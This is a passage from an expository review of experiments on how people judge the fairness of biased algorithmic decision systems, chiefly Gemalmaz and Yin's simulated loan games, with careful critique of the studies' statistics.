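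Self-interest is the obvious explanation for why failing lowered the ratings, but some workers may also have taken their failure as evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. If a worker is sure she deserves the qualification, it would be reasonable for her to rate the algorithm lower when it fails her, especially on a scale that covers mistakes. Of the 579 workers, 426 expected to pass, so many of them could have reasoned this way.

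Workers who expected to fail rated the algorithm lower when it failed them than when it passed them (p = 0.02), and those who expected to fail and did gave the lowest ratings of all. A purely rational account predicts the opposite. The result counts against that account, though not decisively, because people can expect to fail without thinking they deserve to. The woman over 54, for example, expected a bad result because she distrusted the system, and a fail would have confirmed her suspicion.

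### Whose ratings changed most?

Wang and colleagues found no sign that women reacted more strongly than men to the biased table, even though it showed a much higher error rate for women than for men. They estimate that bias lowered men's ratings by 0.10 points more than women's, with a 95% interval from 0.58 points more to 0.38 points less. That interval is wide enough to include an own-group effect nearly as large as the average effect of bias.

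The comparisons by age and race are even less informative. Participants over 45 had the highest error rate of the three age groups, and their estimated reaction was 0.10 points stronger than that of people aged 25 to 45, with a standard error of 0.31. (The published breakdown puts 423 of the 579 workers over 45 and 107 between 25 and 45. The reverse seems more likely on Mechanical Turk, so the labels may have been switched.) White participants, who had an error rate of 0.7%, seem to have minded the bias less than others, but the standard error is larger than the estimate. The published table has no row for Black people, who would have had to choose "Other", a group with an error rate of 14.1%.

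All of these comparisons take one characteristic at a time, so they don't show which participants belonged to groups with high error rates overall. Wang and colleagues could average the error rates of each participant's groups and test whether people with higher averages reacted more strongly to the biased table. For example, a white man of 30 belongs to groups with error rates of 2.6%, 3.6% and 0.7%, an average of 2.3%, while the average for an Asian woman of 50 is 9.0%. Until someone runs that test, the 0.40 points should be treated as the effect of seeing unequal error rates, and that effect may combine concern for equality with worry about one's own group.

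Reactions to failing differed more clearly. Women lowered their ratings by 0.56 points more than men did. People without a bachelor's degree lowered theirs by 1.14 points more than people with a postgraduate education, whose ratings barely depended on the result. Wang and colleagues suggest that education helps people think beyond self-interest. People with higher degrees may also have less need of better-paid tasks on Mechanical Turk. Only 70 participants had a higher degree, and the analysis tested 22 interactions, of which about one would reach significance by chance.

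### A good result makes the procedure look fairer

A much larger experiment confirms that personal results matter, but it did not vary equality between groups, so it can't show which matters more. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, had 929 people in Germany use what looked like a live AI system that allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. Participants chose a username, entered their preferences and waited while 40 other people supposedly did the same. Each participant then got their preferred option in two of the four scenarios and an alternative in the other two.

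Esch and colleagues asked separately about the fairness of the result (distributive fairness) and of how the system reached it (procedural fairness). On five-point scales, getting the preferred option raised ratings of distributive fairness by 1.44 points and of procedural fairness by 0.83 points, or 36% and 21% of the distance from the lowest rating to the highest. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, failing changed ratings by 17% of that distance.

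The effect on distributive fairness is not very surprising, because a system that ignores what a person asked for has arguably given her a worse allocation. The effect on procedural fairness is more informative, because Esch and colleagues assigned the results at random and the procedure was the same whether a participant won or lost. Participants also knew that no real kindergarten places were at stake. But each participant saw both good and bad results within a few minutes, and this contrast may have made the difference in ratings larger than it would be for a single decision.

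Research on human decisions suggests that a fair procedure reduces the effect of a bad result. *High procedural fairness* describes more than 40 other studies in which the favourability of a result mattered less for employees' support when they considered the procedure fair. Esch and colleagues looked for a similar effect by giving participants no explanation of the decision, a short summary of the factors behind it, or a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network. On average, the explanations made no difference to the ratings, and the data favoured the view that they did not reduce the effect of a bad result either. In the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, no description of how the algorithm was developed significantly changed the effect of failing.

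Procedures may still matter to people who lose. An explanation is only one part of a fair procedure, and Esch and colleagues acknowledge that theirs covered how the system decided but not why it reached a particular result. Nobody could appeal, correct an error or argue their case. Those opportunities might help someone with a bad result more than a diagram does.

### When consistency matters more than winning

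*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) provides some evidence against the idea that self-interest dominates. Participants earned tokens worth real money by a coin toss, by counting zeros in a grid, and by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. The researchers then paired them up, and either another person or an algorithm decided whether to redistribute the tokens from each source within the pair. The algorithm chose each division at random, with probability proportional to how often 506 survey respondents had thought it fair.

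A strict egalitarian would split everything, someone who thinks people should keep what they worked for might split only the coin-toss tokens, and a libertarian would leave all the tokens where they were. Because the algorithm drew a separate decision for each kind of token, it sometimes produced a combination that no familiar principle supports, such as splitting the puzzle tokens but not the coin-toss ones. The human decision makers occasionally did this too.

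The published version of *Ruled by robots* (2024) focuses on the sessions in which participants could choose between a human and an algorithm. These involved 212 people, 20 of whom acted as decision makers. An inconsistent decision lowered perceived fairness by 1.38 points out of seven, and losing tokens overall lowered it by 0.90 points. Participants didn't seem to mind decisions that followed a principle other than their own. Some objected even to inconsistency that benefited them. One participant who had gained from a redistribution of effort and puzzle tokens wrote that it was unfair to the other player.

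However, the figure for lost tokens understates how much the personal result matters, because the regression includes a participant's final lead over her partner as a separate variable. If a participant won 100 tokens in the coin toss, her partner won none, and the decision maker splits them evenly, her lost tokens lower perceived fairness by 0.90 points and her lost lead lowers it by another 0.46. The total drop of 1.36 points is practically the same as for an inconsistent decision. The estimate for inconsistency is also fairly imprecise, because less than a tenth of the decisions were inconsistent. The experiment shows that people care about consistency even when they can gain from its absence, but not that they care about it more than about their own result.

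Chugunova and Luhan also tested the effect of possible discrimination. Everyone chose between a painting by Klee and one by Kandinsky, a classic way to create groups with no history or status. In some sessions, the participants and any human decision maker could see one another's choices, so the decision maker might favour those with the same taste. In the 2022 analysis, which covers all 362 people in the experiment, revealing the choices lowered perceived fairness by about 0.29 points, while losing tokens lowered it by 0.72. The ratio is close to the one Wang and colleagues found, probably by coincidence, because possible favouritism over a painting is a much weaker form of bias than unequal error rates shown in a table.

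The direction of the possible bias made no reliable difference to perceived fairness. Participants whom the bias might have favoured lowered their ratings about as much as those it might have harmed. This is hard to explain by self-interest, though the effect of revealing the choices was only marginally significant in that analysis (p < 0.1).

The same experiment also allows a cleaner test of self-interest, because participants rated one of the decisions twice. They first rated it knowing how many tokens each player had but not what the tokens were worth. Chugunova and Luhan then revealed the exchange rates, which differed between the three kinds of token, and asked again. The decision and the numbers of tokens had not changed, but participants who turned out to have earned more money now rated the decision as fairer. The two researchers returned to this finding in *A matter of principle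 or a matter of money* (2026). That article is probably not an independent replication, because a summary of it, *How Monetary Stakes Reframe Fairness Perceptions*, reports 334 participants, exactly the number left in the 2022 experiment without its 28 human decision makers.

The money changed people's judgements only modestly. Ratings before and after the announcement correlated at 0.81, and the average fell by 0.1 points. Most participants seem to have formed a view of the decision before they knew what it was worth to them, then adjusted it slightly in their own favour.

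## In repeated decisions, what do people respond to?

Most participants in those experiments judged one decision or a few unrelated ones. But a business owner may apply to the same bank year after year. She learns something from each answer about her own chances and about how the bank treats other people, and she can stop applying if she doesn't like what she learns. Gemalmaz and Yin's loan game measures how fair people find the bank after they have dealt with it for a while, and how long they keep applying.

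### How the loan game works

Each participant, an American worker on Mechanical Turk, plays the owner of a small business. A computer randomly gives her a colour and a range of credit scores 30 points wide. It also gives her a credit history, a home and an industry, which make the profile more realistic but don't affect the bank's decisions.

She starts with 600 coins and can play up to ten rounds. An application costs 50 coins, and an approved loan brings in 100. She has to apply in the first round but can end the game by leaving before any later round. After each application she learns her own result and sees two flowcharts of the bank's decisions, one for reds and one for blues. The flowcharts cover between 1,000 and 1,200 simulated applicants, though Gemalmaz and Yin told participants that these were other people.

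The coins are worth $1.50 per 500. After the fee, an applicant gains 15 cents if approved and loses 15 cents if refused, so she comes out ahead on average only if her chance of approval is above 50%.

| Applicant | Chance of approval | Average gain or loss per application |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased bank, high score | 70% | +20 coins |
| Unbiased bank, low score | 30% | −20 coins |
| Biased bank, red with a high score | 90% | +40 coins |
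| Biased bank, red with a low score | 40% | −10 coins |
| Biased bank, blue with a high score | 50% | 0 |
| Biased bank, blue with a low score | 20% | −30 coins |

Someone who knew these odds and cared only about money would keep applying to the unbiased bank if she had a high score and leave after one round if she had a low one. At the biased bank, belonging to the favoured group shouldn't change her choice, because a red applicant with a low score still loses money on average. Belonging to the disfavoured group matters more, because a blue applicant with a high score has nothing to gain from staying, while at the unbiased bank she would make a profit.

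### The bank that favours one colour

In the first experiment, Gemalmaz and Yin randomly assigned 809 participants to either the unbiased bank or the bank that favoured reds. Bias barely changed the average fairness rating, because the drop among blues (0.68 points, p = 0.039) nearly cancelled the rise among reds.

The number of rounds in which people applied shows the same pattern. Participants at the biased bank applied in only 0.12 fewer rounds on average, but blues applied in 0.69 fewer (p = 0.023) and reds in 0.58 more. The increase for reds is not statistically significant.

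Comparing the favoured reds with the disfavoured blues gives a clearer answer. Their ratings differ by 1.25 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 points based on the published standard errors. Those errors also imply a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the difference is about 0.3 standard deviations. This is fairly good evidence that the bank's treatment of a participant's group affected her rating, either through her own odds or her group's lead.

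### Deserving and undeserving applicants

The reactions also depended on the applicant's credit score. Gemalmaz and Yin numbered the twelve score ranges from 0 to 11 and let the effect of the biased model change steadily from one range to the next. The table uses their coefficients to estimate this effect at the middle of the low scores and the middle of the high scores. Each figure is the difference from the rating of a participant with a similar score at the unbiased bank.

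| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured group | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| Disfavoured group | −0.4 | −1.0 |

Ratings of the biased bank rose most clearly among participants it favoured despite their low scores. Gemalmaz and Yin write that favoured participants with high scores raised their ratings less. But their coefficients suggest that a typical high scorer didn't raise her rating at all, although an increase of about half a point is also compatible with the data.

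People's own prospects do not easily explain this pattern. The biased model raises a high-scoring red's chance of a loan by 20 percentage points and a low-scoring red's by 10. If participants rated the bank by their own odds, high scorers should have been more pleased than low scorers.

Gemalmaz and Yin emphasise that the low scorers did not deserve the loans by the bank's own standard, so their reaction may have been self-serving. But low scorers may also have had lower expectations, because the instructions told them that a higher score meant a better chance of approval. A low scorer could then be pleasantly surprised by a 40% chance, while a high scorer might think 90% was only what she deserved.

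High scorers also had a better reason to object to the bias. The bank wrongly refused half of the blue applicants with high scores. It refused 80% of those with low scores, but those refusals were correct by its own standard. So a red applicant with a high score could have rated the bank lower out of concern for other high scorers, even though the bias helped her. We can't tell these explanations apart without asking participants what they expected and whom they compared themselves with.

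The pattern itself needs confirmation. The score changed the effect of being favoured (p = 0.014) and the effect of bias in general (p = 0.027). But Gemalmaz and Yin tested six interactions with the score, including those involving the number of rounds, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests.

The researchers also measured how much participants valued fairness by asking whether they agreed with four statements, one of which was that they would stop using an unfair AI system even if it tended to favour them. People who scored higher rated every bank as less fair and left sooner, but the researchers found no sign that they reacted more strongly to the biased bank. People may overstate their principles, but participants answered after the game, so their experience of the bank may also have affected their answers. For example, a favoured participant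 who had just played ten rounds might be reluctant to agree that she would stop using an unfair system.

### Holding one's own chances fixed

In the follow-up experiment, Gemalmaz and Yin recruited 636 new participants, kept their chances the same in every condition and varied only the bank's treatment of blues. Participants stayed for about the same number of rounds in all three conditions, but their fairness ratings differed. Unexpectedly, they rated both unequal banks as fairer than the unbiased bank, and they gave the highest ratings to the bank that treated their own group worse. In the first experiment, by contrast, participants whose group was treated worse had lowered their ratings.

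The evidence for this reversal is weak. The difference in perceived fairness from the unbiased bank had a p-value of 0.011 for the bank that disfavoured participants and 0.066 for the bank that favoured them. If the three conditions had about equal numbers of people, the two biased banks were only about 0.7 standard errors apart, so we can't say with any confidence which one participants found fairer.

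Both comparisons also rely on the same participants at the unbiased bank. If that group happened to include many harsh raters, both unequal banks would seem better by comparison. Judging from the published results, a single test of whether the three averages differ would give a p-value of about 0.03. That result deserves attention, but it isn't strong support for a surprising finding.

Gemalmaz and Yin could easily check this. The unbiased bank used the same rules in both experiments, so its ratings should be about the same in each. If they were clearly lower in the follow-up, an unusual comparison group would probably explain the other two banks' high ratings.

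### "Me", "me against others" and "us"

To find out why people would call a bank fair when it disfavoured them, Gemalmaz and Yin read what participants at that bank had written. Some of those who thought it fair mentioned how it treated applicants in general. One liked that most people with high scores were getting loans, and another was pleased that people with low scores still had a chance.

The two researchers concluded that people may see fairness as having several parts. One is "me", or how often the bank approves my applications. Another is "me vs. others", or whether my group has an advantage over the other one. A third may be "us", or how readily the bank lends to people of any colour.

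The last part could explain why participants gave high ratings to the bank that disfavoured their group. That bank approved the largest share of applicants overall (57.5%), and perhaps this mattered more to participants than their group's disadvantage. The bank that favoured their group approved the smallest share (42.5%), so there the group's advantage would have to matter more than the low approval rate. This is possible, but if different considerations can matter most at different banks, the explanation could fit almost any ranking of the three.

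The comments don't settle the matter. Gemalmaz and Yin quote comments only from participants at one bank, and don't say whether participants at the other two wrote about generosity less often. One of the quoted participants also called the bank fair because it seemed to go by credit scores. That participant was praising the bank for judging people by their qualifications, which a strict bank can also do.

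The idea that people care about the total has better support from economics. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin had participants divide money in several simple games. Participants cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest ones, than about reducing differences. Someone with these preferences could well prefer a bank that lends more, even if the extra loans go to the other colour.

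There are two reasons to be cautious about the parallel. First, Charness and Rabin's participants gave up money to help others, while giving a high fairness rating costs nothing. Second, the extra loans in the follow-up experiment went to the group that was already better off, so participants who are especially concerned about those who have least have less reason to welcome the extra loans.

### What the combined regression implies

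To estimate the weight of each part, Gemalmaz and Yin combined the data from both experiments. For each participant they calculated the bank's approval rate for people of her colour and score category, and its approval rate for everyone, in the rounds she had played. Leaving out the constant, an adjustment for risk attitude and a small one for the experiment, their equation is:

rating = 0.81 × own chance + 0.92 × advantaged − 0.30 × disadvantaged + 10.49 × overall approval rate

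Chances and rates run from 0 to 1, so a bank that approves 10 percentage points more of its applicants is rated about 1.05 points higher. "Advantaged" and "disadvantaged" are 1 or 0, as before. The coefficients for "advantaged" and the overall approval rate are statistically significant, but those for "disadvantaged" and own chance are not. "Me" therefore has the least support of the three parts for fairness ratings. A participant with a 70% chance of a loan would rate the bank only about 0.3 points higher than one with a 30% chance.

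The next table works out what the equation implies for each biased condition, compared with the unbiased bank, and sets it beside the effect in that experiment alone. ­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­­

 The separate effects for the follow-up are rough conversions of the published p-values, assuming that ratings varied as much as in the first experiment.

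| Condition | Own chance | Own group's standing | Overall approval rate | Implied effect | Effect in that experiment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, own group favoured | +0.12 | +0.92 | 0 | +1.04 | +0.57 |
| First experiment, own group disfavoured | −0.12 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.68 |
| Follow-up, own group favoured | 0 | +0.92 | −0.79 | +0.13 | about +0.7 |
| Follow-up, own group disfavoured | 0 | −0.30 | +0.79 | +0.49 | about +1.0 |

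The equation gets all four directions right but not the sizes. It overestimates the enthusiasm of favoured participants in the first experiment, and it accounts for only a small part of the rise at the bank that favoured participants in the follow-up.

Changing the weights on own chance and overall approval would not fix this. In the first experiment, own chances rise by 15 points for favoured participants and fall by 15 for disfavoured ones, while the overall rate stays the same. In the follow-up, the overall rate falls by 7.5 points in one condition and rises by 7.5 in the other, while own chances stay the same. Adding the favoured and disfavoured effects within each experiment therefore cancels these influences and leaves only the sum of the two coefficients for the group's standing. That sum should be the same in both experiments, but it is about −0.1 in the first and about +1.7 in the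 follow-up. The combined equation gives an intermediate value of +0.62.

The gap between the two sums is about two standard errors, so it could be partly chance. The coding may also contribute, because "Advantaged" is 1 whether the group's lead is 30 points, as in the first experiment, or 15, as in the follow-up. This treats both leads as having the same effect.

Because of this compromise, the combined equation implies that people like being ahead about three times as much as they dislike being behind. This is odd because people usually mind losses more than they enjoy gains, and the first experiment on its own gives a slightly larger effect for the disfavoured group.

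Gemalmaz and Yin also replaced the overall approval rate with the rate among high scorers, and then with the rate among low scorers. The coefficients were 7.06 and 14.72 respectively. Between the unbiased bank and the bank that disfavoured participants, the approval rate rises by 10 percentage points for high scorers and 5 for low scorers, so the implied effects are 0.71 and 0.74 points, practically the same as the 0.79 points for the overall rate. As Gemalmaz and Yin acknowledge, the experiments therefore can't show whether people value loans for everyone or only for those who deserve them.

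They call the analysis exploratory, and it should also be treated that way because the regression tested the idea of "us" on the same participants whose follow-up had produced it, through a surprising result and the accompanying comments. A new experiment that raised the overall approval rate without changing anything else would be a much better test.

### Staying with the bank

In the combined data, only a participant's own chance of approval reliably affected how long they stayed. An increase of 10 percentage points went with about 0.37 more rounds, while the group's standing and the overall approval rate made almost no difference.

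This estimate fits both experiments well. In the first, the biased bank changed a participant's chance by an average of 15 percentage points, which should add or remove about 0.56 rounds. Reds actually stayed 0.58 rounds longer and blues 0.69 rounds less. In the follow-up, participants had the same chance at every bank and stayed equally long at each.

People responded to their odds much less than a pure profit-seeker would. The estimate implies that a participant with a 70% chance applied in about 1.5 more rounds than one with a 30% chance, whereas a profit-seeker would have applied in nine more. Some may have enjoyed the game or needed several rounds to work out their odds. The stakes were also small, at 15 cents.

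The regressions don't account for whether the bank actually approved or refused the participant. Her "own chance" is the bank's approval rate for simulated applicants like her, so two people with the same colour and score have almost the same value even if the bank approved one and refused the other. Since everyone had to apply in the first round, and the bank decided partly by chance, Gemalmaz and Yin could compare people with the same odds who got different first results. That would show whether a single refusal drives people away or lowers their fairness ratings, as it did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

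People can also disapprove of a bank without leaving it sooner. High scorers rated the biased bank as less fair than the unbiased one, but the researchers found no significant drop in how long they stayed. A bank that looked only at who kept applying could miss this disapproval.

Gemalmaz and Yin also point out that if people leave when their prospects are poor, a group with a low approval rate will gradually disappear from the bank's data, and a model that learns from those data may get worse at judging that group. Equal error rates would not prevent this. In the earlier example where more reds than blues had high scores, the unbiased model approved 62% of reds and 46% of blues. Based on the estimate from the loan game, we would expect blues to apply in about 0.6 fewer rounds than reds on average, even though the bank treats people with the same score alike. We don't know how large the effect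 is outside the game. A business that badly needs a loan might keep applying despite poor odds, while one that can try several other banks might leave after a single refusal.

### Does repetition itself matter?

Wang and colleagues found that unequal error rates lowered fairness ratings by about 0.26 standard deviations. In the first loan experiment, the average effect of bias was about 0.03 standard deviations, and the upper end of its 95% interval was about 0.17. A small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

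Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that repetition may be responsible. Favoured participants can profit from the bias by applying repeatedly, and disfavoured ones can boycott the bank, so both may come to think more about their own gain than about equality. They also point out that red and blue lack the history that race and gender have. A third difference is that the flowcharts clearly showed whom the bias helped, while Wang and colleagues' table of error rates did not.

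We can't tell from the loan experiments whether repetition matters, because nobody was limited to a single round. Some participants left after one round, but they chose to and probably differed from those who stayed. To test this, an experiment would need a group that can apply only once and then rates the bank.

It would also help to ask people how fair different parts of a game were. Claure, Narcomey and colleagues did this in *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (2026), using a version of the video game Space Invaders. In their first experiment, 40 people competed against a robot while a second robot helped both sides. The helper supported both sides equally in the first game, then favoured one side for half of each later game. Participants watched recordings of their games and rated, from 1 to 5, how fair the support had been to them at the beginning, middle and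 end.

When the robot showed favouritism early, the average rating fell from 2.88 to 1.92 by the middle of the game, and recovered only to 2.22 after the robot returned to equal support. Claure and colleagues found no reliable difference between the participants the robot favoured and those it disfavoured. With 40 people, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, and losing out to a robot may not feel like losing out to a person. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people stop minding bias when it helps them.

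In a second experiment, Claure and colleagues had 72 people play in pairs and paused the game after each minute to ask for a rating. Ratings of a biased robot were 3.05 and 3.17 at the first two pauses but 2.38 at the end, when participants also learned whether they had won a $2 bonus. Ratings of an unbiased robot hardly changed when the result became known. In the loan game, participants rated the bank only after their last round, when they knew how many coins they had left, so their final balance may have similarly influenced their answers.

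The effect of bias also depended on what participants had expected. At the end of the game, those who had expected equal treatment rated a biased robot at 2.11 and an unbiased one at 3.85. Among those who had expected bias, the ratings were 2.66 and 3.43, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody in the loan game had dealt with a bank that treated both colours equally before meeting a biased one, which may partly explain why bias had so little effect on average. People might respond much more harshly to a bank that treated both colours alike for five rounds and then began to favour one.

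## Does the chance to improve change how people judge a biased model?

In the loan games of 2022, an applicant with a low credit score could keep applying or leave, but she couldn't improve her score. Real borrowers can often pay off debts, correct mistakes in their files and apply again a year later. Someone who can improve her chances might be more patient with a bank that disfavours her group, because she can offset some of the disadvantage. Or she might resent the bank more, because she has to work for a chance that the other group gets without effort.

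Gemalmaz and Yin added this option to the loan game in 2024. In three studies, with 368, 713 and 416 participants, applicants could pay to try to raise their credit score, and a higher score improved their chance of getting a loan.

### Paying for a better score

In the 2022 game, the bank only distinguished high scores from low ones. In the new game, the chance of approval under the unbiased model rose with the score, from 15% for the lowest score to 85% for the highest. The biased model raised one group's chances by 10 percentage points and lowered the other's by 10, so two people with the same score could have chances of approval that differed by 20 points.

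| | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model, each group | 15% | 85% |
| Biased model, favoured group | 25% | 95% |
| Biased model, disfavoured group | 5% | 75% |

An applicant's attempt to improve could fail. In Studies 1 and 3, attempts succeeded 44% of the time, whatever the applicant's score. In Study 2, the success rate depended on the score, and Gemalmaz and Yin tested two versions. In one, the rate rose from 8% for the least qualified applicants to 80% for the most qualified, and in the other it fell from 80% to 8%.

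The two versions of Study 2 give someone who starts at the bottom very different chances of moving up. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, she needs an average of 12.5 attempts to move up once, and has only a 22% chance of doing so within three. If each has an 80% chance, she needs an average of 1.25 attempts and will almost certainly move up within three.

### Who marked the biased model down?

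In Study 1, participants in the disfavoured group rated the biased model 1.41 points lower than participants at the unbiased bank rated its model. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or a quarter of a point on each of the six statements in the total. In Study 3, the biased model disfavoured women, who lowered their ratings by almost the same amount. In Study 2, the drop was large when improvement was hardest for the least qualified, and small and statistically unreliable when it was easiest for them.

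Gemalmaz and Yin found no comparable drop among participants whose group the model favoured. The table shows how each group's ratings changed compared with the unbiased bank. The figures for favoured participants in Studies 1 and 2 are rough estimates calculated from the published average effect of bias, assuming the favoured and disfavoured groups were about the same size.

| Version | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Disfavoured group | Favoured group |
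|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 44% | −1.41 | about +0.2 |
| Study 2, hardest for the least qualified | 8% rising to 80% | −2.14 | about −0.8 |
| Study 2, easiest for the least qualified | 80% falling to 8% | −0.63 | about −0.1 |
| Study 3, real gender | 44% | −1.38 | +0.23 |

On average, disfavoured participants lowered their ratings by about 1.4 points, while favoured participants hardly changed theirs. Favoured participants' pleasure at being ahead may have cancelled out their discomfort with the gap, so this difference doesn't show that people mind bias only when it hurts them.

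Across all four versions, participants rated the biased model about 0.7 points lower than the unbiased one, with a rough 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.2. Study 3 alone was too small to establish an effect of this size. So the 2024 experiments provide some evidence that inequality between groups lowers ratings on average, although nearly all of the reduction comes from lower ratings by the people it hurts.

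These results also test the equation that Gemalmaz and Yin fitted to their two earlier experiments. For a bank that changes people's chances by 10 points in either direction and leaves the overall approval rate unchanged, the equation predicts a rise of about 1.0 points among favoured participants and a fall of about 0.4 among disfavoured ones. Both predictions are about a point too high, but the predicted difference between the two groups, 1.4 points, is very close to the 1.3 points in the new data.

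The equation seems to capture how much own-group standing matters but not how people at a biased bank compare with people at an unbiased one. This fits the suspicion that the unbiased bank in the 2022 follow-up happened to get harsh raters. The new studies don't prove this, but they make it harder to believe that people like a bank more for being unequal.

None of the three studies included a bank where applicants couldn't improve, so we can only compare the results with the first experiment of 2022. Favoured and disfavoured participants differed by 1.25 points in that experiment, and by about 1.3 when they had the option to improve. These gaps are similar, but the earlier bank changed people's chances by an average of 15 percentage points rather than 10, so participants in 2024 may have reacted more strongly to each percentage point they gained or lost. To find out whether the option makes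 a difference, Gemalmaz and Yin would need to randomly assign people to games with and without it.

### Me against others, and me against my past self

Gemalmaz and Yin consider two comparisons that participants might make when they judge the bank. The first is with other people. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people evaluate themselves this way, and he called it social comparison. The second is with the person one used to be or expects to become, which Stuart Albert called temporal comparison in 1977.

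Comparisons with another group and with one's own past can give opposite results. Suppose a disfavoured applicant has a 35% chance of a loan, pays to improve her score and now has a 45% chance. An applicant in the favoured group with her new score has a 65% chance. She is 10 percentage points better off than she was a few rounds ago, but still 20 points behind him. Whether she rates the system as fair in the survey may depend on which comparison she has in mind.

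This could explain the pattern in Study 2. When the first steps are easy, a disfavoured applicant with a low score soon sees her chances rise, and her progress may distract her from the other group's better odds. When the first steps are nearly impossible, she pays without making progress, so she is more likely to notice those better odds.

Participants' comments show that some people reason in each of these ways, but they can't show how many do, or whether the comparison shaped a rating or only helped to justify it afterwards.

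A bigger problem with the first comparison is that disfavoured participants in 2024 were both behind the other group and 10 points less likely to get a loan than people at the unbiased bank. Their lower ratings could therefore come from their own worse odds, not from comparing themselves with the other group. Only the 2022 follow-up avoids this problem, because it held participants' own chances fixed. Its results are weak, but they are the most direct evidence available on social comparison in this game, and they don't support the idea that being behind is enough to make a bank seem unfair.

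Another possible explanation, besides progress, is that participants may judge bias by the ratio between the groups' chances rather than the difference. The difference is 20 percentage points at both ends of the scale, but the ratio changes. At the highest score, the favoured group's chance of a loan is 95% and the disfavoured group's is 75%, so the first is about a quarter higher. At the lowest score, the chances are 25% and 5%, so the favoured group gets loans five times as often. When improvement is hardest for the least qualified, more people remain at the bottom, where the ratio is largest. Participants who judge by ratios would therefore object more to bias in that version, even if they never thought about their own progress.

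Gemalmaz and Yin could separate these explanations with the data they have. Among people with the same score, chance determines whose attempt succeeds, so they could compare disfavoured participants whose first attempt succeeded with those at the same score whose first attempt failed. They would need to make the same comparison at the unbiased bank, because success probably makes people happier with any bank. If progress softens the reaction to bias, a successful first attempt should raise ratings more at the biased bank than at the unbiased one.

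### Two effects that nobody compared

All this assumes that difficulty made a difference in Study 2. That is less certain than it looks, because Gemalmaz and Yin found a reliable effect in one version but not in the other, and did not test whether the two effects differed.

The statistician Andrew Gelman describes the mistake this invites in *the difference* (2005). Researchers often find that one effect is statistically significant and another is not, then try to explain why they differ without checking whether the difference could be due to chance. He gives an example in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). A p-value of 0.005 looks like strong evidence and one of 0.2 looks like nothing, but if they come from two identical experiments, the estimates are only about 1.1 standard errors apart, a gap that chance alone often produces.

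The error has affected well-known work. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* discusses an experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect on how much money people handed over in a game of trust, but not in a similar game that involved only risk. The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust between people, but they had not tested whether its effects in the two games differed.

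The published intervals for Study 2 allow a rough version of the missing test. The difference between the two effects (−2.14 and −0.63) is −1.51 points, with a 95% interval of about −3.3 to 0.3 and a p-value of around 0.1. The data somewhat favour the view that difficulty matters, but the interval includes zero, so they are also compatible with no difference.

The other two studies give a further reason for doubt. The midpoint of the two effects in Study 2 is −1.39, almost the same as the effects in Study 1 (−1.41) and Study 3 (−1.38). Four experiments of this size would quite often produce estimates this scattered even if disfavoured participants always lowered their ratings by about 1.4 points, however hard it was to improve.

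A larger experiment could show whether the difference is real. If the true difference is 1.5 points, a study with the same design would need roughly 2,100 participants, about three times as many as Study 2 had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The true difference may well be smaller, because researchers are more likely to remark on a gap when chance has exaggerated it. In that case, the study would need even more participants.

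### A lower opinion, but the same behaviour

Gemalmaz and Yin found that bias changed what disfavoured participants said about the bank, but they found no effect on their behaviour. People applied for about as many loans from the biased bank as from the unbiased one, and tried to improve their scores about as often. This was true even in Study 3, where the model discriminated by gender.

The finding seems to conflict with the first loan experiment of 2022, where disfavoured participants applied in 0.69 fewer rounds. But by the same rough test as before, the difference between the 2022 and 2024 effects on applications also falls short of the 5% level, so the conflict may not be real. If the effects do differ, one possible reason is that people keep applying when they have the option to improve, because a disfavoured applicant with poor odds no longer has to choose between accepting them and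 leaving.

The new studies were also less likely to detect an effect. The new bank's bias was smaller. By the 2022 estimate, its 10-point cut in disfavoured people's chances should lead them to apply in only about 0.37 fewer rounds. If the number of applications varied as much in 2024 as in 2022, the standard error in Study 1 would have been around 0.45, larger than the expected effect, and a study like that would fail to detect the effect about seven times out of eight.

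Comparing favoured participants directly with disfavoured ones would be more sensitive, because their chances differ by 20 points rather than 10, and so would combining Studies 1 and 2. With both changes, the expected difference would be about 0.74 rounds, with a standard error of about 0.3, which would probably be enough to detect an effect of the size seen in 2022. Until somebody does this, the lack of an effect on applications is weak evidence that bias does not affect behaviour.

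If people cared only about money, we would expect bias to change who applies, but not by much. An application still breaks even at a 50% chance of approval, so bias changes the profitable choice only for people whose scores put them near that point. For example, an applicant with a 55% chance at the unbiased bank should apply there, but if the biased model disfavours her, her chance falls to 45% and she should stop or try to improve first.

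Financial self-interest gives even less reason to expect differences in attempts to improve. Moving from the lowest score to the highest raises an applicant's chances by 70 percentage points under the unbiased model, and by the same amount for both the favoured and disfavoured groups under the biased model. The biased model raises or lowers a group's chances equally at every score, so it doesn't change how much a better score helps. A disfavoured applicant therefore has the same financial reason to improve as anyone else, as long as she means to keep applying.

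The bank in the 2022 study was biased in a different way. A high score was worth 40 points more than a low one at the unbiased bank, but at the biased bank it was worth 50 more for red applicants and only 30 more for blue applicants. If Gemalmaz and Yin had let people improve their scores at the biased bank, blue applicants would have gained less from doing so than red applicants. Blue applicants might therefore have tried less often, ended up with lower scores, and seemed to deserve fewer loans.

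A model's decisions may affect people's willingness to invest in their qualifications, which is one of the main reasons to study self-investment. In their 2022 paper, Gemalmaz and Yin cite theoretical research on this effect. The 2024 experiments don't rule it out, because their bank gave both groups the same return on a better score. They show only that a model that handicaps a group by a fixed amount doesn't noticeably discourage its members from trying to improve.

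### Can a company read fairness from engagement?

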